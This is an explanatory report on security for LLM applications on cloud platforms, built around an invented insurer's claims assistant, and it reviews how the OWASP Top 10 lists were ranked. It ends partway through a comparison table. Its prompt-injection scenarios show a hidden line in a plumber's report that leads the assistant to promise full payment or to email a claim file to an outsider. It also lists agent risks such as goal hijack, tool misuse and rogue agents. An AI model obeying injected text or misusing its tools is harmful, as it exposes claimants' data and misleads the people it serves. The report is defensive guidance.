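# Security safeguards for AI applications on cloud platforms and the OWASP guidance for LLM applications

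## The parts of an AI application on a cloud platform, and who secures each

An LLM application is software that sends text or other input to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output. Examples include customer-service chats, document summarisers and coding assistants. Organisations often build them on a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, where they rent computers and storage and can also rent the model. A managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure OpenAI, is a cloud service that runs models that customers call through an API (an interface through which one program calls another), so the customer does not operate the model servers.

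Much of the work of securing an AI application is the same as for any other cloud software. The new difficulty is that a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common weaknesses in web software, also publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition is from August 2026. Its entries, like the cloud providers' safeguards, apply to particular parts of an application, so it helps to know those parts first.

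### The claims assistant

Suppose that an insurer runs a claims assistant for its policyholders. The insurer, the assistant and everything that happens to them are invented, and later sections return to them. The assistant has six parts:

- a chat page, where a policyholder who has signed in types questions and reads answers;
- orchestration code, an ordinary program that the insurer wrote and that passes material between the other parts;
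- a document index, which holds policy wordings, the insurer's handling guides, and the letters and reports that claimants and tradespeople send in;
- a managed model, which the orchestration code reaches through the cloud provider's API;
- a tool that reads the claims database;
- a tool that sends email.

A policyholder whose kitchen flooded types, "Why did you cut my claim, and can you email me the reason?" The browser sends the question to the orchestration code with a session token that proves who signed in. The policyholder can write anything in the question, including someone else's claim number, but the token comes from the insurer's sign-in system and is much harder to fake.

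The orchestration code then looks for relevant documents. It has the question converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with others to find texts of similar meaning. The index compares this list with those of its stored passages and returns the closest, perhaps two from the policy wording, one from a handling guide and one from a plumber's report on the kitchen. Searching a document store and giving the model the results before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The insurer can change the information the assistant uses by changing the documents, without retraining anything.

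Next the code assembles the context window, which is all the input the model receives for one response. Here it contains the insurer's instructions, descriptions of the two tools, the conversation so far, the four passages and the question. The instructions and tool descriptions make up the hidden context, which the policyholder doesn't see.

This step combines trusted and untrusted text. The insurer wrote the instructions, the policyholder wrote the question, and a plumber the insurer has never met wrote one of the passages. The code can label each piece, but the model still reads a single sequence, and a sentence in the plumber's report that looks like an instruction may change the response. This is prompt injection, which has its own section. Foundation models also "have no concept of access control" over data stored in them or supplied with a request, according to AWS's *AI Security Scoping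 Matrix*, so the model can repeat any passage in the context window to whoever is asking.

The model's first reply is a short piece of structured text that names the database tool and gives a claim number. A tool is a function that the application makes available to the model. The model only produces the text, and the orchestration code determines whether the query runs. If the query runs, the code adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The database record contains the claimant's own description of the damage, so this step adds more untrusted text to the context window.

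The second reply names the email tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and a body. The code emails the message and calls the model a third time. The third reply is an answer, which the code sends to the chat page for display. The browser and the email system are both sinks, components that receive model output and act on it. If an answer contains HTML, the browser will treat it as part of the page unless the insurer's code neutralises it first.

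One question has required three calls to the main model, a document search, a database query and an email. Ready-made products follow much the same process. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists five steps for Copilot, its family of assistants: the user enters a prompt, the system retrieves company data, the system sends the prompt and data to a model, the model generates a response, and Microsoft filters and formats the response before the user sees it.

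### Agents, MCP and permissions

An agent is an LLM application in which the model chooses and carries out a series of tool calls. The claims assistant is a simple agent. Its model chose to read the database and then write an email, an order that nobody had programmed. Microsoft (2026) treats this as an identity and authorisation problem, because agents run tools in sequence "while no single human explicitly approves each step".

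An agent's freedom is partly a design choice. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, sets out a scale of autonomy in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The scale runs from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where it takes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. The assistant would be at L2 if a claims handler had to approve each email, and at L4 if it sent emails by itself and staff dealt only with exceptions. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* similarly sorts agents into four scopes by degree of agency and human oversight.

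The insurer wrote its two tools itself, but it could have connected outside ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data through servers. An MCP server sends the application a list of its tools with a description of each, and the application places those descriptions in the context window. Using outside tools would have saved the insurer work, but someone else would have written part of the hidden context.

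When the orchestration code queries the database, the database identifies it by its workload identity, the cloud account that a program runs under and that determines what it may access. Least privilege means giving each user, program or tool only the permissions its task needs. The claims assistant would be able to read claims and send email from one address, but not change a claim, delete a record or read payroll. Microsoft warns that an agent without a managed identity and least-privilege roles may read or alter sensitive data beyond what its owner intended. Such access or changes can also be hard to spot because, according to the security trade publication SC Media, the logs contain legitimate calls from an authorised account and not the hostile text that led to them.

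Even a tight workload identity does not stop one policyholder from seeing another's claims. The assistant serves every policyholder, so its identity must be able to read all their claims, and that identity alone does not show whether a request comes from the owner of the flooded kitchen or from a neighbour. The orchestration code therefore has to take the customer number from the session token and restrict the query to it, whatever claim number the model's reply contains. AWS likewise concludes that the application should enforce least privilege before any data enters the context window.

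### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers have long divided security between themselves and their customers. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. This division depends on what the customer rents. For LLM applications, customers commonly host a model on rented machines (infrastructure as a service, IaaS), call a managed model service (platform as a service, PaaS), or buy a finished assistant (software as a service, SaaS).

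Microsoft divides responsibility for AI most explicitly, using three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Customers who host a model or call a managed one are responsible for prompt engineering, integration with business systems, plugin settings and what Microsoft calls application safety systems. With Copilot, Microsoft takes on those technical duties, and the customer remains responsible for training users, setting usage policies and reviewing outputs. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists data, identities and access, the devices people connect with, and configuration choices as responsibilities the customer always keeps. It also names prompt injection as a risk the customer needs to address through input validation, access controls and monitoring.

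Google Cloud divides responsibility similarly for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, while customers manage access to their data, secure and monitor their own applications, and comply with the laws that apply to them. When Google identifies vulnerabilities in its ready-made containers and machine images, it issues new versions, but customers who run their own models on them must set their services to use the latest version or upgrade by hand.

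*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) gives a finer breakdown, listing for each control what Google does without any action by the customer and what the customer should add. For example, Google trains its Gemini models to resist hostile prompts, and the customer can add a screening service in front of them. By default, Vertex AI, the service the paper describes, logs prompts and responses only for abuse monitoring, so an insurer that wants a record of what its assistant read and wrote has to arrange one.

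AWS had published no shared responsibility model specific to AI when CoSAI approved its framework in May 2026. What it offers is the scoping matrix (also known as the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix), which sorts uses of AI by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns:

- Scope 1: staff use a public chat service.
- Scope 2: the organisation buys business software with AI features inside.
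- Scope 3: it builds its own application on somebody else's model.
- Scope 4: it fine-tunes such a model on its own data.
- Scope 5: it trains a model from scratch.

The claims assistant is in Scope 3, for which AWS gives a nearly identical example, a customer support chatbot that uses RAG and calls Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. The matrix is useful for identifying which questions to ask, but less useful for determining who patches what. An insurer that installed an unmodified open model on its own rented servers would arguably still be in Scope 3, but it would also be responsible for an operating system and a model server, which Bedrock customers don't manage.

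The table shows who secures each part of the claims assistant, based on the Microsoft, Google and CoSAI divisions of responsibility. The entries for the first two arrangements apply if the insurer writes its own orchestration code.

| Part | Insurer hosts the model | Insurer calls a managed model service | Insurer buys a finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, host machines | Provider | Provider | Provider |
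| Operating system and model server | Insurer | Provider | Provider |
| The model | Insurer selects, deploys and tests it; its maker documents known weaknesses | Provider or model maker; insurer evaluates and chooses | Provider |
| Filters on prompts and responses | Insurer | Provider supplies basic filters; insurer adds what its application needs | Provider |
| Instructions to the model | Insurer | Insurer | Provider |
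| Document index | Insurer | Provider secures any managed search service; insurer controls contents and access | Provider runs the search; insurer controls access to its documents |
| Tools and their permissions | Insurer | Insurer | Provider builds them; insurer chooses which to enable and for whom |
| Chat page, orchestration and output code | Insurer | Insurer | Provider; insurer checks how staff use the answers |
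| User accounts and data classification | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished assistants and move to the managed service only when these fall short. Microsoft sells such assistants, but the advice does follow from the division of work, since finished assistants (the last column) leave the insurer with the least to build and defend. The insurer must still manage file permissions. Copilot can read whatever the user has permission to view, so if the insurer carelessly opened a folder of medical reports to all staff, any of them could search it by asking a question.

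The document index is the row with the least settled ownership. CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party, and its framework names an owner for each kind of text that reaches a model. On a managed platform, it assigns the system prompt to the customer and the model's built-in safety prompts to the model provider. Retrieved documents, the route by which the plumber's report got in, are the only kind it lists as "shared". Until a contract says otherwise, the insurer would be wise to treat those documents as its own responsibility.

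### What a provider's certification covers

Cloud providers hold certifications such as SOC 2 Type II (an independent auditor's report on how well a company's controls worked over a period) and ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security). CoSAI lists these certifications among the platform provider's duties, and an insurer that calls a managed model can rely on them for the platform rows of the table.

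Suppose the insurer's provider holds both, but the insurer has made mistakes, such as instructing the model to treat everything in the document index as official. The plumber's report contains a line telling the assistant that the claim is fully approved, so the assistant promises the policyholder full payment. Every certified control worked, because the provider's job was to run the model on the text it received. The insurer may still have to answer for the promise. CoSAI describes an airline whose chatbot contradicted the company's actual bereavement policy. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02.

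Permissions can also fail without any obvious sign. If the database tool accepts any claim number in the model's reply, the neighbour can enter the number of the flooded-kitchen claim and read the file. The provider's access system would allow this because it enforces the permissions the insurer granted, which covered every claim. Similarly, if the insurer's chat page inserts the text from the managed service without neutralising HTML, code hidden in a document can run in the policyholder's browser. An audit of the provider would find nothing wrong in either case, because the insurer set the permissions and built the page.

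The provider side still has duties in such a case. CoSAI works through a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's filters and exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for protections such as isolation between customers, which limit how far the damage spreads. The application developer answers for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and planning for incidents. Our insurer is both developer and deployer, so the last two sets of duties are both its own. (CoSAI assigns accountability only; who pays is a matter for contracts and the law.)

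As evidence for the platform layer, CoSAI asks for SOC 2 reports and filter configurations. For the application layer, it asks for architecture documents, safety tests, records of what the agent did, and proof that a person can stop the agent. The insurer has to produce the application-layer evidence itself, because no provider has seen its instructions, its database permissions or the code behind its chat page.

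## The OWASP lists and how the 2026 ranking was made

OWASP publishes everything for free, which helps explain why companies with no other connection to it cite its documents. It is neither a regulator nor a standards body, and Respan (2026), a vendor of monitoring and testing software for LLM applications, points out that OWASP describes its documents as awareness and guidance and that they have no legal force of their own. The insurer from the previous section would not break a law simply by ignoring the Top 10. But auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, so the insurer may still have to explain to a large client how its claims assistant deals with each entry.

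The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the branch of OWASP that produces the AI lists, reports more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn and says that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest LLM Top 10. The list has had three main editions. The first appeared in 2023, and the 2025 edition came out in November 2024. The release page for the current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), is dated August 3, 2026, though some press reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, give August 4.

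### The ten entries and their numbers

The table lists the current entries and the number each risk had in the earlier editions, followed by its old name if that was different. The definitions are condensed mainly from Respan's.

| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 | LLM01 |
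| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an answer, a tool call, a log or another channel | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs | LLM06 | LLM08 |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or program from outside is compromised, or is not what it claims to be | LLM03 | LLM05, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
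| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with data or training so that the model misbehaves | LLM04 | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model | LLM10 | LLM04, Model Denial of Service |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output is credible enough for a person or program to act on it | LLM09 | LLM09, Overreliance |
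| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract or work out the instructions, tool descriptions or policy text given to the model | LLM07, System Prompt Leakage | none |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in storing and searching embeddings leak data or distort what the model reads | LLM08 | none |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes model output to a browser, database or other component without checking it | LLM05 | LLM02, Insecure Output Handling |

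Two entries from 2023 have no row because OWASP merged them into other entries in the 2025 edition. Model Theft (LLM10:2023) became part of Unbounded Consumption. Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07:2023) was split between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

An identifier is therefore ambiguous without a year. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. If the insurer's testers reported "an LLM06 finding" in 2025 and a new security manager looked it up in the 2026 list, the manager might set a spending limit when the problem was an email tool with too many permissions.

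Only Prompt Injection has kept the same rank in every edition. Excessive Agency has climbed from eighth to sixth to third, while Improper Output Handling has dropped from second to fifth to tenth. Unbounded Consumption was fourth in 2023 under its old name, then fell to tenth and is now sixth.

Accounts of the new edition often get these movements wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a web security vendor's otherwise detailed summary, calls Excessive Agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, but Unbounded Consumption rose four. Sensitive Information Disclosure was sixth in 2023, so it has not been second in every edition either. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary page from a risk management vendor, counts four entries that moved by three places or more, but its table shows only three.

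OWASP widened the existing categories in the 2026 edition and added no new ones, reasoning that small new entries would have divided the list without improving it. For example, Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and Improper Output Handling includes insecure code that coding assistants write. These changes also affect the ranking, because a category that covers more kinds of failure will include more incidents.

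### Votes and incidents

For the earlier editions, OWASP ranked risks only by the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, who voted on which mattered most. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built programs called classifiers to read each record and sort it into a category. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records (about 86%) had enough detail to sort.

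The ranking gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. They thought 25% was enough for the data to move an entry "a tier" when it differed sharply from the vote.

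The two sources disagreed most about these entries:

- **Prompt Injection** came first in the vote. On incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten altogether.
- **Misinformation** came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

The vote and the record were closer on other entries. Invicti says they fully agree only on Sensitive Information Disclosure. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's press release, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, instead names Excessive Agency as the clearest case of agreement. Both could be right if the vote and the record ranked Sensitive Information Disclosure the same and both moved Excessive Agency up, but neither source gives the underlying ranks.

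Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the higher ranking of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that AI systems need agency to find and repair their own security gaps, so restricting them could leave organisations less secure. His objection is mostly to the remedy of restricting agency. Even if he is right, the incident record could still show that damage happens most often where a model has too much freedom.

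### The missing formula

"75% vote, 25% incidents" sounds like a complete recipe, but it does not say what OWASP weighted. Suppose that it simply averaged ranks, so that each entry's score was

score = 0.75 × (rank in the vote) + 0.25 × (rank in the incidents),

with the lowest score taking first place. Prompt Injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so its score would be at least 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would score 2.0 and beat it easily. Sensitive Information Disclosure may well be such an entry, given that it finished second and that the two sources agreed on it. Even an entry that came third in both would score 3.0 and finish ahead of Prompt Injection.

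Misinformation, by contrast, fits this formula fairly well. If it ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incidents (invented ranks, but consistent with the descriptions), it would score 7.25, about what one would expect for seventh place. So simple averaging of ranks could explain the treatment of misinformation but probably not that of the other disputed entry.

OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, in which case the size of a lead matters. With these weights, Prompt Injection stays ahead of another entry as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. For example, if both scales run from 0 to 100 and Prompt Injection gets 100 in the vote and 5 in the incidents, its total is 76.25. An entry with 70 in the vote and 80 in the incidents totals 72.5 and ranks below it. With 80 in the vote, that entry would total 80 and rank above it. Prompt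 Injection could have come first under this method, but only if the voters put it far ahead of everything else.

The leads' remark about moving an entry by a tier may instead mean that the vote sorted the risks into broad groups and the incidents could move an entry up or down a group. That would explain Misinformation's modest rise, but it would not obviously explain why Prompt Injection stayed first, since its low incident count should have moved it down a group. Invicti says the entry keeps first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for that low count. If that is literally true, the project leads used their judgement to make an exception for it.

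OWASP's press release does not give the formula, the vote totals, the number of incidents in each category or the classifiers' error rate, and neither do the accounts by Invicti, Respan, Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and ReversingLabs. The error rate could matter a good deal if the classifiers confused neighbouring categories.

The answer matters little for the insurer. Under simple averaging, Prompt Injection would probably still have ranked near the top, and the claims assistant would still read letters from strangers. But Prompt Injection's first place came from the vote, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the incident data, which supported a lower rank.

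### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases and the count understates the risk. This is possible, since good defenses can keep the count low even when attackers are still interested.

But the low count could have several other explanations. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely installed products, so that users know what to patch. An attack that tricks the insurer's own assistant will usually not get an entry, because nobody else has anything to patch. A database of AI harms depends on someone noticing a harm and making it public. The insurer itself might not know about the attack, since the assistant's logs can look legitimate.

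Some failures of the claims assistant are more likely than others to reach a public database. If the assistant wrongly tells the owner of the flooded kitchen that the claim is fully approved, the owner has the message on screen and good reason to complain, perhaps to a newspaper or a court, so the failure could easily reach a database as misinformation. If hidden text in a plumber's report makes the assistant email a claim file to an outsider, the owner sees nothing unusual and the insurer's email system records a normal delivery, so the failure would probably never reach one.

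Even if the second failure became public, a classifier would have to choose a category for it. The attack began with Prompt Injection, succeeded because of Excessive Agency and ended in Sensitive Information Disclosure. Respan's definition of Excessive Agency applies regardless of what made the model misbehave, so a record that described only the unwanted email could reasonably go in that category. Reports often describe the damage in more detail than the cause, and sorting them by damage would lower the count for Prompt Injection even if no defence had worked.

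OWASP makes this allowance for only one entry. If successful defence hides incidents, it should also hide some involving unsafe output, which web developers have spent decades defending against, and data leaks, which companies spend heavily to prevent. OWASP would need to estimate how much defence reduces the incident count in each category before using this to explain a difference between categories.

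The explanation is harder to interpret because Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti takes the low incident count to mean that "the defenses are working". Both could be true if tight permissions and other safeguards around the model prevent damage after an attack fools the model. The incident count alone cannot show this, because it does not separate attacks that failed from attacks that fooled the model but did no harm.

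Checking the "defense effect" would require counting attempts as well as successes. Cloud providers could publish how many suspected injections their filters block, preferably with an estimate of how many they miss. Researchers could also compare organisations that use similar assistants with different levels of protection. If the explanation is right, the less protected organisations should have many more incidents. None of the published accounts includes such a comparison, so for now the "defense effect" is a plausible guess.

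Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, gave ReversingLabs a technical reason to take prompt injection seriously: instructions and data share one channel, so each safeguard lowers the probability of an attack "without reaching zero". Researchers can test that claim by attacking applications, without waiting for companies to disclose their failures.

### Misinformation and the limits of counting

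OWASP reads the gap on Misinformation as a warning that practitioners have fallen behind. Wrong answers used to stay in a chat window until a person read them, but now they may trigger a tool call, become part of a program or authorise an action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent ticket about a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The same assistant could do more harm if it had permission to change production systems.

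That is a good reason to worry about wrong answers in agents, but the incident record overstates the case in some ways. Misinformation is a broad category, and its victims can often see it, as the flooded kitchen example suggests. Some voters may also have regarded wrong answers as a quality problem for product teams and saved their votes for attacks. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm.

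A raw count also gives every incident the same weight, whether a chatbot quotes the wrong opening hours or leaks a thousand medical reports. The record supports the claim that misinformation causes trouble more often than practitioners assumed, but it doesn't show whether that trouble is worse than what other entries cause. To establish that, OWASP would need to record the size of each loss and, ideally, how many applications were exposed to the risk.

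The project leads mainly advise containment, which means designing the system around a model to limit the harm an attacker can do after deceiving it. They recommend this instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. According to ReversingLabs, the leads say they can now support this advice with evidence from the incident data. The incidents do show that models and the systems around them fail in practice, but measuring how well containment works would require comparing applications that have it with applications that don't.

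The ranking is a reasonable guide to which risks an organisation should check for, but a poor guide to the order in which it should fix them. Improper Output Handling is last, and Patel says it fell because other risks became more urgent, not because safety improved. If the insurer's chat page displays whatever HTML the model produces, that problem deserves attention before several higher-ranked risks. Data and Model Poisoning is fifth, but an insurer that trains no models of its own has fewer ways to be exposed to it. It still has to watch its document index.

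### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 the GenAI Security Project published another ranking, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint says that more than 100 people contributed and that the review board included members from Microsoft, AWS, Cisco and NIST, the US standards agency. The ten entries, whose numbers start with ASI for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, are:

- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** content that the agent reads redirects it towards an attacker's goal.
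- **ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation:** the agent uses a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose.
- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse:** an attacker exploits the agent's broad or long-lived credentials.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** unvetted frameworks, connectors or MCP servers bring in untrusted code.
- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution:** ordinary text ends up as running code outside the intended limits.
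- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning:** someone plants false information that the agent later treats as its own knowledge.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** someone forges or replays messages between agents.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** one bad decision spreads through connected agents and automated systems.
- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation:** a person approves a harmful action because the agent controls what the person sees and the person trusts it too readily.
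- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** an agent operates outside its policy while appearing legitimate.

The OWASP LLM Top 10 covers a model that is a component inside an application. The project leads say that once the model becomes an actor, with tools, memory and effects on other systems, the risk "moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10".

The lists are not divided this neatly, because Excessive Agency, which is largely about tools and their permissions, remains third on the LLM list. For the same reason, CyberSaint's summary that the LLM list covers a model's output and the agentic list covers a system's actions is too simple. CyberSaint's practical rule is better. An application that only generates text needs the LLM list, while one that can call a tool, write to another system or pass work to another agent needs both. OWASP also recommends reading the two together.

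The claims assistant clearly needs both, since it queries a database and sends email. In the attack through the plumber's report, the hidden text is Prompt Injection on one list and Agent Goal Hijack on the other, and the unwanted email is both Excessive Agency and Tool Misuse. The agentic list adds most where the LLM list has little to say. If the insurer required a claims handler to approve each email, ASI09 would prompt it to ask whether the handler sees the real recipient and full text or only the assistant's own summary. ASI07 and ASI08 would become relevant if the assistant started passing work to, say, a separate payments agent. (The Agent Control Standard, which the project has since adopted, concerns the enforcement of limits while an agent runs, and the section on tools deals with it.)

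### The OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange is a separate project, founded by the software engineer Rob van der Veer. It is a long online reference on AI security and privacy that its contributors keep updating, and it has no ranking. It groups threats by whether an attacker reaches the system through normal use, during development, or by attacking the software while it runs. For each threat, it describes possible controls in much more detail than a top ten allows. Its contributors have also supplied material for international and European standards on AI security.

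The Exchange covers all kinds of AI, including systems without a language model. Suppose the insurer adds a program that estimates repair costs from photographs. A claimant might alter a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mistakes a small water stain for a collapsed ceiling. Neither Top 10 is designed for attacks on image classifiers, but the Exchange covers this kind of attack, which it calls evasion, and lists ways to make it harder.

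## Access, networks and default settings on the cloud platform

Several risks on OWASP's lists do more damage when the program behind an application has more access than it needs. A cloud platform can restrict which models that program calls, how it proves its identity and which addresses it contacts. Most of these restrictions are optional, and the customer has to set them up.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a companion service to Amazon Bedrock, runs the agents customers build. Microsoft Foundry runs both models and agents on Azure. Google's equivalent is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which *Securing the Agentic Era* (Dooskin, 2026) describes as the successor to Vertex AI. Much of the security research still uses the name Vertex AI.

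### Who may call which model

Every call to a managed model comes from an identity, usually the calling program's workload identity, and the platform checks that identity's permissions before running the model. Amazon Bedrock customers also had to activate each model by hand until AWS dropped that step on October 15, 2025, as it announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

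Under the current rules in AWS's *Request access to models*, the first call to another company's model starts a subscription in the background and counts as accepting the model's licence. Anthropic's models usually require a one-time form, but otherwise a developer at the insurer could send real claim letters to a new model before anyone had read its terms.

An administrator can block a Bedrock model, either in one account or across the organisation, by denying the permission to invoke it. Denying only the permission to subscribe does not stop the first call, because Bedrock starts the subscription itself and calls may succeed for up to 15 minutes while it finishes. It also has no effect on models from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and several others, which AWS doesn't sell through its marketplace. Deleting a model's access doesn't block it either, because the next call creates the access again.

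The insurer could write that denial to cover every model except approved ones, as a policy in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* does. This suits the insurer better than a list of forbidden models, which would leave every new model available until somebody added it. If somebody forgets to add a model to the approved list, a developer's call is refused and the developer complains, which is easy to fix. Neither policy affects what the assistant sends to an approved model, so the plumber's report with its hidden instruction still reaches the model.

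### Credentials and API keys

A program can prove its identity with temporary credentials, which the platform issues to the program's workload identity and replaces automatically. It can also send an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Keys are convenient for a first experiment, but they often end up in shared code and on old laptops.

AWS's *API keys* describes two kinds for Bedrock. A short-term key expires with the session that produced it, after 12 hours at most, and has the same permissions as the person or program that generated it. A long-term key lasts until a date the customer chooses and belongs to a new user account with permissions of its own. AWS recommends long-term keys only for exploration, and administrators can forbid them or cap their life at, say, 90 days. A thief who copied such a key on its first day could use it for 180 times as long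 as a 12-hour key. (Theft of model access for free use is a problem of its own, which the section on cost deals with.)

On Azure, the choice between an API key and Microsoft's sign-in system, Entra ID, affects permissions as well as time. Microsoft warns that an API key gives full access to the service, whereas Entra ID uses roles that grant particular actions. Microsoft says customers can switch keys off for a whole subscription or group of resources. Google's agents run under a service account, an identity for a program. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, either Google manages this account or the customer creates one, and customers can also use a newer feature called agent identity.

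Short-lived credentials help least against an attacker who controls the running program. The program must be able to fetch its own credentials, so the attacker can fetch them too and replace them when they expire. In that case, the credentials' permissions matter far more than their lifetime.

### Private endpoints

A model service normally has a public internet address. A private endpoint gives it an address inside the customer's network, which AWS calls a virtual private cloud (VPC). AWS offers these endpoints for Bedrock and says programs can use them without an internet connection. That is probably the main benefit for the insurer, because ordinary API traffic is encrypted anyway, but a program with no internet connection has fewer ways to send data to outsiders.

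The default policy on a Bedrock endpoint allows full access to the service. AWS's sample replacement permits only two kinds of model call, but it still lets any identity make those calls to any model, so the insurer would have to restrict it further.

A private endpoint doesn't close the public one. On Azure, Microsoft explains, the same web address leads to the private endpoint from inside the customer's network and to the public endpoint from anywhere else. Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access* lists disabling public access as a separate step. It also lists creating private endpoints for the storage, search and database accounts that an agent uses, because Azure doesn't create those endpoints automatically. In April 2026 the new Foundry portal did not support full network isolation, and Microsoft directed customers who needed it to the classic portal or to programming tools.

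AgentCore has a similar trap. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes four arrangements, each stricter than the one before:

1. The agent has a public address, and its traffic crosses the internet in both directions. This is the default, although callers still have to authenticate.
2. The agent gets a connection into the customer's VPC, so that it can reach a private database. Its public address stays open.
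3. A policy on the agent refuses callers from outside a chosen network, and callers inside the network use a private endpoint.
4. The VPC has no internet connection, and the agent reaches each AWS service it needs through a private endpoint.

A customer who stops at the second arrangement might well think the agent is private, because it is connected to the private network.

Google Cloud customers can likewise define private paths, Google Cloud says, from an agent to its tools and to other agents.

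### Outbound traffic

After a successful prompt injection, the attacker usually needs a way to get the data out. Egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses a program may contact, makes that harder. Foundry has an optional managed network for this purpose. Microsoft says that when a customer enables it, the chosen isolation mode governs all of the agents' outbound traffic.

Google's main equivalent is VPC Service Controls, which puts a boundary around a customer's Google services and restricts the movement of data across it. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces a preview feature that applies rules to individual agents. Such a rule could give the claims assistant a tighter limit than a marketing agent in the same company.

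AgentCore's code interpreter, which runs code that a model has written, has its own network modes. AWS's *Resource management* lists a sandbox mode with limited access to AWS services, a public mode with internet access, and a VPC mode that connects the interpreter to the customer's network.

Egress control can't do much to stop data from leaving through destinations that the application needs. The claims assistant has to send email, and an email that carries someone's claim file to an outsider goes through the same permitted mail service as any other. Cloud storage has a similar problem, because an attacker can rent space from the insurer's provider.

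### Encryption keys and organisation-wide policies

The large cloud providers encrypt stored data by default, normally with keys that they manage. Customers who manage their own key can decide who may use it, review its use and disable it, which makes the stored data unreadable. Encryption protects the data from someone who obtains the stored files without permission to use the key, but not from someone who acts through the assistant, because the platform decrypts the passages before passing them to the model.

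Support for security controls also varies between services. Google Cloud's *Scale your agents* lists support for customer-managed keys in the services that run agents, keep their memories and execute their code, but not in Example Store. A Google Cloud table for the wider platform covers four security controls, including customer-managed keys and VPC Service Controls. It marks all four for the platform, one for RAG Engine and two for Vector Search. An insurer that keeps claimants' letters in a RAG Engine or Vector Search index should therefore check that product's controls separately.

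Organisation-wide policies apply settings to every account, so a hurried team can't skip them. Microsoft, for example, provides ready-made Azure policies that disable API keys, close public access or configure private endpoints. Some policies prevent or change a setting, while others only report it. Either kind protects only as well as the setting it checks, as the AgentCore example below shows.

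The table compares the three platforms. Providers revise their documentation often, so each entry ends with the date of the version it describes.

| Control | Amazon Bedrock and AgentCore | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
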